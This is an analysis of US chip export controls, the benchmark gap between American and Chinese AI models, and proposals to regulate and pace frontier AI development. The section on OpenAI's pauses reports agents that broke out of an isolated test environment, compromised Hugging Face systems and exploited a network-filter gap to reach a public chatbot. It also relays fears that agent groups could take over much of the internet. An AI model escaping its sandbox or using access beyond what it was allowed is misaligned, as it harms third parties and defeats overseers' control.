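Huawei's research budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, but it had been growing faster before Washington listed the company in 2019. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, it grew by about 19 percent a year between 2015 and 2018 and by about 12 percent a year over the next four years. A simple before-and-after comparison of the budget's size would miss this slowdown and could make the increase look like a response to the listing.

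Market shares raise the same difficulty. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study in which China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Most of that period came before the October 2022 controls.

CSIS reasonably replies that the program had money but lacked customers. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and tools because they were better. The government wanted Chinese producers to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached only about 30 percent. The controls gave buyers a reason to accept worse products, because a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, and 35 percent by 2025.

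Whether that jump is larger than the old trend depends on the shape of the trend. If the toolmakers' share had risen steadily from zero in 2014 to 15 percent in 2021, it would have reached about 24 percent in 2025 at the same pace, leaving 11 points to be explained by the controls and other changes. If it had instead been doubling every three years, it would have reached 38 percent without the controls. New industries often grow exponentially, but according to CSIS, demand for Chinese tools was still weak in 2021, so the controls probably did speed up the switch.

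The shift from foreign to Chinese suppliers has been clearest in older, mainstream chips, which the American controls mostly don't cover. CSIS attributes the shift partly to fear of future restrictions, and also to government orders and improvements in Chinese chips. In 2024, for example, Beijing reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The controls may have made such orders easier to justify.

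*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) covers a report that credits the restrictions with helping Chinese companies remove weak points in their supply chains. This fits CSIS's argument about customers. But removing those weak points was also an aim of the 2015 program, so a list of those fixed since 2022 would not by itself show how many China would have fixed without the controls.

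The historian Chris Miller, by contrast, suggests that without the controls SMIC might have become one of the world's largest makers of advanced chips. SMIC had state money, a huge home market and plenty of engineers, and with EUV machines it could have avoided much of its multipatterning. In 2020 the United States also put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometers or below.

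Machines alone would not have made SMIC a leader, though. Samsung can buy EUV machines and is still a distant second to TSMC. SMIC would also have had to win customers from TSMC, and Huawei would have had little reason to switch if the United States had not banned TSMC from selling to it. The ban left SMIC as Huawei's main lawful option for advanced chips, so the controls gave SMIC a large customer while denying it the best machines.

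Miller's counterfactual and CSIS's evidence can both be right, because China can make a growing share of its own chips while having fewer and worse chips than it would have had without the controls. CSIS accepts that the equipment controls have kept China from going beyond 7 nanometers in the near term. For advanced chips this decade, Miller's view seems more persuasive, since SMIC's extra practice can't make up for the machines it can't buy. The argument that controls backfire is stronger for mainstream chips and for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese products were already good enough for nervous customers to try.

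The balance could change in the 2030s if those tools and the experience of using them help China build a complete supply chain. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. It recommends that Washington combine narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American research.

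## AI models compared: what the gap between American and Chinese systems shows

The firm studies provide little evidence about advanced AI chips, but anyone can test the models trained on them. Chinese models should trail American ones if export controls work, but not if Chinese manufacturing and ingenuity have overcome the controls. For most of 2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind on the broadest tests. Supporters of the controls can cite this gap, while critics can point out that it is smaller than Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips would suggest.

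### How many months behind

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

The lag is how long ago American models reached the same ability. V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

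DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so those contests no longer separate the models. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek could decide which results to report.

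CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Its overall performance matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which is the source of the average American lead of seven months cited earlier. That average covers 2023 to the start of 2026, a period in which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI later put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

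Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, seemed to end China's lag in July. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to RANE (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

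The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put K3 only one to two months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but four to five months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. K3 also did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. CAISI reported that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks in joint tests by the British and American governments. In the same tests, K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

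| Measure | Chinese model, 2026 | Comparable American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| Epoch AI index | Kimi K2.6, April | Between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 5–8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
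| Epoch index, estimated by scaling01 | Kimi K3, July | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4–5 months |

K3's near-parity on the Artificial Analysis index did not last. By December 8, no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. But the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

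### Why the figures differ

Public tests tend to overstate the abilities of models whose developers trained with those tests in mind. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its index may understate the gap. The gap could also be overstated, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and *How far behind are open models?* notes that a faulty setup can lower the scores. CAISI avoided most of this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

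Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. The first American model to score clearly higher, Gemini 3 Pro, was then five months old, while GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, was eight months old. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the 7.8-point gap between the two models equals almost seven months of progress at that rate.

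Percentages are even less informative, because they depend on where the scale puts zero, which on Epoch's index is arbitrary. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. On Epoch's index, K2.6 was only 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but that difference represented more than half a year of progress.

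All these lags also measure how long ago American models first had the ability that Chinese models have now. A government may instead want to know how long a rival will take to gain a new capability, which is harder to estimate. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its release in April 2026.

### The models the public can't use

Public rankings can miss much of the American lead, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's staff were using a version of it in February, about two months before the selected partners got access. In CAISI's tests, Mythos scored 80 percent on PortBench, while the public Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GLM-5.2 scored 42. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building a working attack on browser software, Mythos scored 57 percent, Opus 38 and GLM 21. Artificial Analysis left Mythos out of the July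 ranking in which K3 came third.

The blogger suspected at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. The December ranking fits that suspicion, since later versions of both models were near the top. American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which the blogger thinks could hide another month of their lead. Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too, but they have kept their best ones private less often.

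### How a large compute gap fits with a small model gap

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a gap of seven to one in accumulated supply. It did not produce a seven-to-one gap in anything that benchmarks measure, partly because the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Epoch's estimates for four models show how quickly:

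| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 far outscored GPT-4 with a fifth of its training compute, and came within four points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but only a very large error in them would change the overall conclusion.

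Much of the saving comes from designs that use only part of the model at a time. The Chinese delivery company Meituan built LongCat 2.0 with 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, but only about 48 billion of them are active for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the active parameters times the pieces of text, or tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

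Cunningham (2026) calculated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the same training would have needed 33 times as much computing power with every parameter active. Kimi K3 probably needed only about 2.4 times as much as LongCat. But American laboratories can use the same designs and have more chips. Better algorithms therefore help China reach any fixed level of capability, but they don't remove the American advantage at the frontier.

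Matching an old result also takes less compute than reaching a new one. Suppose a leading laboratory uses 100 units of compute on a new model. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of a program's compute, so about 80 units go to experiments and other development. A follower that knows which ideas worked might skip half of that work and use 60 units. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, waiting six months cuts the follower's 60 units to 60 × 10^(−0.5), or about 19. In this invented example, a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute can stay six months behind indefinitely. It can't overtake the leader this way, because at the frontier it would have to use compute on its own failed experiments.

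Distillation lowers the follower's costs further. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade its own model's work, which doesn't require copying any text. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but outsiders don't know how much these campaigns help. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could training for the skills in that index, or the ease of catching up.

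The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness on hard cyber tasks. A model trained on another model's answers learns best what those answers cover, and American companies try to stop their public models from helping to build attacks, so rivals have fewer answers of that kind to copy.

American companies can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries and hide their models' intermediate reasoning. These steps make copying more expensive, but a competitor can still get some answers through intermediaries. Huxiu nevertheless lists the blocking of distillation, alongside the chip ban, among the main pressures on Chinese laboratories. That is consistent with Gan's model, in which halving the rate of copying delayed a follower more than moderate chip controls did.

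Renting chips abroad also helps Chinese firms. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the compute these firms could rent abroad to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

Chinese laboratories also publish many of their best models, which lets Chinese competitors build on them without repeating the training. American companies benefit too. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on China's Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

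### What a shortage of chips still costs

Testing a model on a benchmark takes only one copy, but a country that wants to use AI widely has to run millions of copies. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's.

Cunningham estimates that those chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4 Flash. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips can serve those customers if most use Flash, but might not if all of them wanted Pro. Agents add to the demand. At a million tokens per task, about what CAISI allowed for hard software and cyber problems, 4 trillion tokens a day cover 4 million tasks. By comparison,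 more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

Prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since a company can sell below cost. In July, K3 was much cheaper per task than its American rivals. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, about five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher.

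The chip shortage may now slow research itself. Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent, and OpenAI's researchers get an average of 5.7 working days of agent labor per day, according to Huxiu. If agents do a growing share of the research, a laboratory with more chips effectively has more researchers. The compute gap would then affect the lead more than it did in 2024 or 2025, when a few clever engineers could make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

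### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the company used them for some of its training. That use may have been limited to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. The company had earlier failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

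LongCat is the best evidence that Chinese hardware can handle pre-training. Meituan said it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham considers the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, but Meituan has not published the run's actual duration or efficiency. Although the training was large-scale, the finished model is not at the frontier and performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models.

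Some of the chips used in the training run may also have contained dies made in Taiwan, although Meituan's description suggests they were domestic. Meituan said the chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and points to the Ascend 910B or something similar. Taiwan's TSMC made many of the Ascend dies from that period.

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for running models. For training, Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as capable as Huawei's 910C and 950DT. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five. A mostly domestic program of that size, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Huawei should make enough of them in 2026 for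 several such programs if Beijing gives training priority over ordinary users. By the time a program finished, however, the American model it aimed to match would no longer be the newest.

### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that reduced access to computing power could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data center target. Executives rarely gain by telling shareholders that growth will slow, so these warnings are better evidence than a government's praise or condemnation of the controls. However, both executives were making predictions within days of the rule, and blaming Washington is a convenient excuse for a delay that might have happened anyway.

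China's own chips can't fill the gap quickly. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest ones, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals. Even the state-owned Global Times, where Tao writes, quoted a Chinese industry expert who said the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time".

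Some of the shortage is Beijing's choice. It has urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those H200s have roughly two-thirds of the processing power of all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing would probably have let them in if it expected a few more months without American chips to be disastrous.

### The missing comparison

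None of these tests can show how Chinese models would have done without the controls. A measured American lead of seven months could mean that the lead would have been two months without the controls and that they added five. It could also mean that the lead would have been ten months without them and that the controls, by spurring Chinese efficiency, shortened it by three. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no before-and-after measurement.

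The French company Mistral, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, offers a rough comparison. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, when DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142. Access to chips is clearly not enough to build a leading model. China's talent and investment might therefore have produced even better models with unrestricted chips, in which case the controls have held it back even though its models are good. But Mistral is much smaller than China's AI industry, and one comparison isn't enough to estimate the delay in months.

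The November rule may provide a better test, because it threatens nearly a third of the compute available to Chinese firms at once. CNBC cited Tao as saying that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the model gap through 2027. If the gap does widen, analysts will struggle to separate the effects of chip access, distillation limits and American AI agents' contribution to American research. The December ranking came less than three weeks after the rule took effect, too soon for the rule to explain much of the 18-point gap.

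## Domestic rules: what happens when a country regulates its own developers

The United States can adopt some domestic rules without losing its lead of about seven months. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans barely shortens the lead, though one that stopped all training for a year could erase it. Opponents of regulation often argue as if every rule would have the same effect as stopping training.

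### Disclosure, testing and liability

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law and doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release models. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

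The law's small penalties suggest that it can do little to slow a company down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published similar safety plans before California required them. Companies have a stronger complaint about having to follow many different state laws at once.

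The EU AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, companies that offer the largest general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue. But the act doesn't make these companies wait for a regulator's approval either.

Most cost estimates for the act cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring software. In 2021 the European Commission, which had proposed the law, estimated that compliance and verification would add at most €14,500 to an average system costing €170,000, or about 9 percent. The Center for Data Innovation put the total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted almost 20 percent less investment in AI. The center belongs to ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help fund. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the center had applied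 the costs of high-risk systems far too widely. Both estimates came from interested parties before the law existed, and neither measures the cost of regulating a frontier model.

The best-known European delays held up product launches. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, and Meta postponed its AI assistant there until March 2025. Privacy law was the main reason for both delays, and both companies kept developing models while they waited. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. That suggests compliance was harder than the Commission had expected, at least for high-risk uses.

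Europe's weakness in frontier AI is poor evidence against the EU AI Act, because European companies were already behind when the act's rules for large models took effect. They also had less capital and fewer data centers.

The US government has gone further than either law at least once. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Such an order costs a company sales, but it slows research much less if the company's own staff can keep using the models.

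Liability gives a developer a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. If the developer expects to pay for that damage, a test that halves the risk is worth up to $50 million to it. The developer can decide for itself whether the test justifies a delay. But a foreign developer with no assets in the country can mostly ignore the court, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

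### Security and limits on pace

Security rules may slow a developer but also protect its lead. Engineers work less freely when only a few of them can access a model's weights, and companies have to spend money and staff time on fixing weaknesses. But a rival that steals the finished weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they protect unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require security from developers, companies that host models and companies that build products on them. OpenAI has an interest here, since it also wants governments to provide cyber defenders with advanced AI, which OpenAI sells.

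Limits on the pace of development can set a country back much more. AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals include several ways to impose them. The simplest is a temporary halt, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety work. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that safety work, so they couldn't easily use it to hide work on stronger models. Publication would also give China any useful discoveries, which is good if they are safety methods but bad if they improve capabilities.

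Another option is to make companies wait after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The more each new model speeds up research, the more a company loses by waiting. The table assumes that a company finishes a better model every four months and that its researchers use the newest model the rule allows.

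| Wait before using a new model for research | Research slows by, if each model makes it 20% faster | Research slows by, if each model doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 6% |
| 60 days | 8% | 25% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Nine months | 33% | 78% |

A seven-month lead over a rival moving at a constant speed would last more than four years in the 12.5 percent case and about nine months in the 78 percent case, by the formula for how long a lead lasts. The same 90-day rule would therefore use up a lead much faster as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the rule is most necessary. This calculation leaves out the further delay to the next model when research slows.

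### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its AI training, pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the slowdown. The first was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second was preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

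The second pause was broader. On September 20 an agent found a gap in the network filters around its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers continued as usual. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from September 20 to October 1.

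OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorized behavior.

Even if the first pause is counted as a complete stop, the two together lasted about 25 days, or 12 percent of a seven-month lead. OpenAI says pausing hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it has an interest in saying so because it wants shared rules that would also bind its competitors. Any harm is hard to see from outside. In the December ranking cited earlier, OpenAI was still near the top and no Chinese model was in the top ten.

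A few weeks of voluntary restraint can't show what a year of compulsory restraint would do. A company that pauses alone loses ground mainly to American competitors, which are often only a few months ahead or behind. A national law would restrain those competitors too, so the main drawback would be losing ground to China.

### "We will lose to China"

American opponents of regulation have used the same argument against very different proposals. In 2024 they used it against California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

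In 2025 the argument moved to the federal level. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and supporters warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. In December President Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws, but Parekh notes that the states kept passing them.

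When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would give up the country's edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but also stay ahead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's second essay was also received coolly outside Anthropic.

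The argument is weak against SB 53, which requires some paperwork from developers. It is stronger against SB 1047, although testing before release takes weeks or months and companies can continue research in the meantime. It is strong against a long halt. But Johnson was attacking a moratorium, and Amodei opposes one too.

### China regulates AI too, but for other dangers

China had binding rules for generative AI before the EU or California did, although people who make this argument often assume that Chinese developers face none. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national filing.

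The main duties concern content. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid anything that might undermine the state. A technical standard that companies follow when they file calls for a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

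| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, largest models | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Large frontier developers | Companies offering the models in the EU | Companies offering services to the public in mainland China |
| **Before release** | Publish a risk report | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Pass a security assessment and file |
| **Political content** | No controls | No controls | Extensive controls |
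| **Models used only inside the company** | Report risk assessments to the state | Limited duties | Exempt |
| **Loss of human control** | Covered | Covered | No binding test |

The last two rows matter most for catastrophic risk. A Chinese laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without filing anything under the Interim Measures. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary guidance. So although China regulates AI, its law does little about loss of control.

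China's experience is also evidence against the claim that regulation ruins an AI industry. Chinese companies must pass a review before launching a chatbot, which neither California nor the EU requires. Their models have still trailed American ones by only 4 to 14 months since 2023. They might have done better without the review, but it didn't stop them from competing.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposals are the most detailed attempt to combine slower development at home with controls abroad. In June 2026, he wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough". By September, he was alarmed by how fast AI was improving itself and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one behind that attack could take over much of the internet.

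The September essay has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might otherwise stop them.
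3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while keeping export controls.

The November 30 essay turned this into an outline for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and limits on the pace of the frontier. According to Parekh, companies would assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release, and government agencies or testers they license could block both releases and training runs. In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute companies use for research, but he now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

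Blocking a training run is much more drastic than anything in SB 53. Parekh compares it to a license to train. Amodei also wants states to be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and he doesn't want complying with federal law to protect companies from lawsuits.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could still drop them.

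Amodei ties pacing to export controls because he thinks any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If a slowdown lasts longer than that, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will move ahead. They may then cause the accidents that American companies were trying to prevent, or give China military dominance. In his view, chip controls increase the time available, and domestic law makes companies use that time for safety.

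A government would find this limit hard to apply because measured leads in 2026 ranged from about two to eight months, depending on the test, and both countries' laboratories have unreleased models. A regulator who assumed an eight-month lead when the real one was four could slow developers down for too long without knowing it. A review every few months would be safer than a fixed pause.

### The critics

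Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that Washington wants technological hegemony. The foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering, and Beijing compared it to a Cold War playbook. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, argued that Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models.

Western critics have made similar complaints. The Decoder found "Cold War logic" in Amodei's June essay. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control of AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination. China's strengths in manufacturing, energy and engineering would still matter.

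Xiang is right that a government has less reason to cooperate if it thinks a safety proposal is designed to hold it back. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This makes the third step harder but doesn't affect the first two, because American companies can admit evaluators and delay training without Chinese consent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) doubt that China's rejection is permanent and expect its position might change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

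In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which would abandon any that got in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks and banks fear heavy fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, but if Anthropic pays the evaluator well, the evaluator depends on the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to stop fraud at its client Enron.

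The November proposal partly answers Karpf's criticism because it would let government agencies stop a release or a training run. It doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or how to keep them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect. The criticism is a reason to make domestic regulation tougher and more independent, not evidence that it is pointless.

Other critics think these restrictions mainly protect established companies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) makes the same charge in its headline. Some in the American industry also blame Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration toward closed models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), but Amodei denies opposing open models.

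This criticism is most convincing for limits on distillation and chip sales, which hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. It is weaker for the power to block training, which would affect the most advanced companies first. Rules that apply only near the frontier also spare most start-ups, although a start-up that reached the frontier would need to build a compliance department, which its older rivals already have.

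### How domestic rules reach foreign developers

A country can influence foreign developers most directly by setting conditions on access to its market. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. In 2023, Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for about a month, until OpenAI made changes. In January 2025, it ordered restrictions on DeepSeek too.

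Control over market access gives a regulator less power over open-weight models. A Chinese developer can publish the weights, sell nothing in Europe and let other people host the model. European authorities can still act against local hosts, but a user with enough chips can run a private copy. No Chinese company was among the first listed signatories of the EU's code of practice for large models in August 2025. A ban on public sales also doesn't affect what a foreign laboratory builds for its own government.

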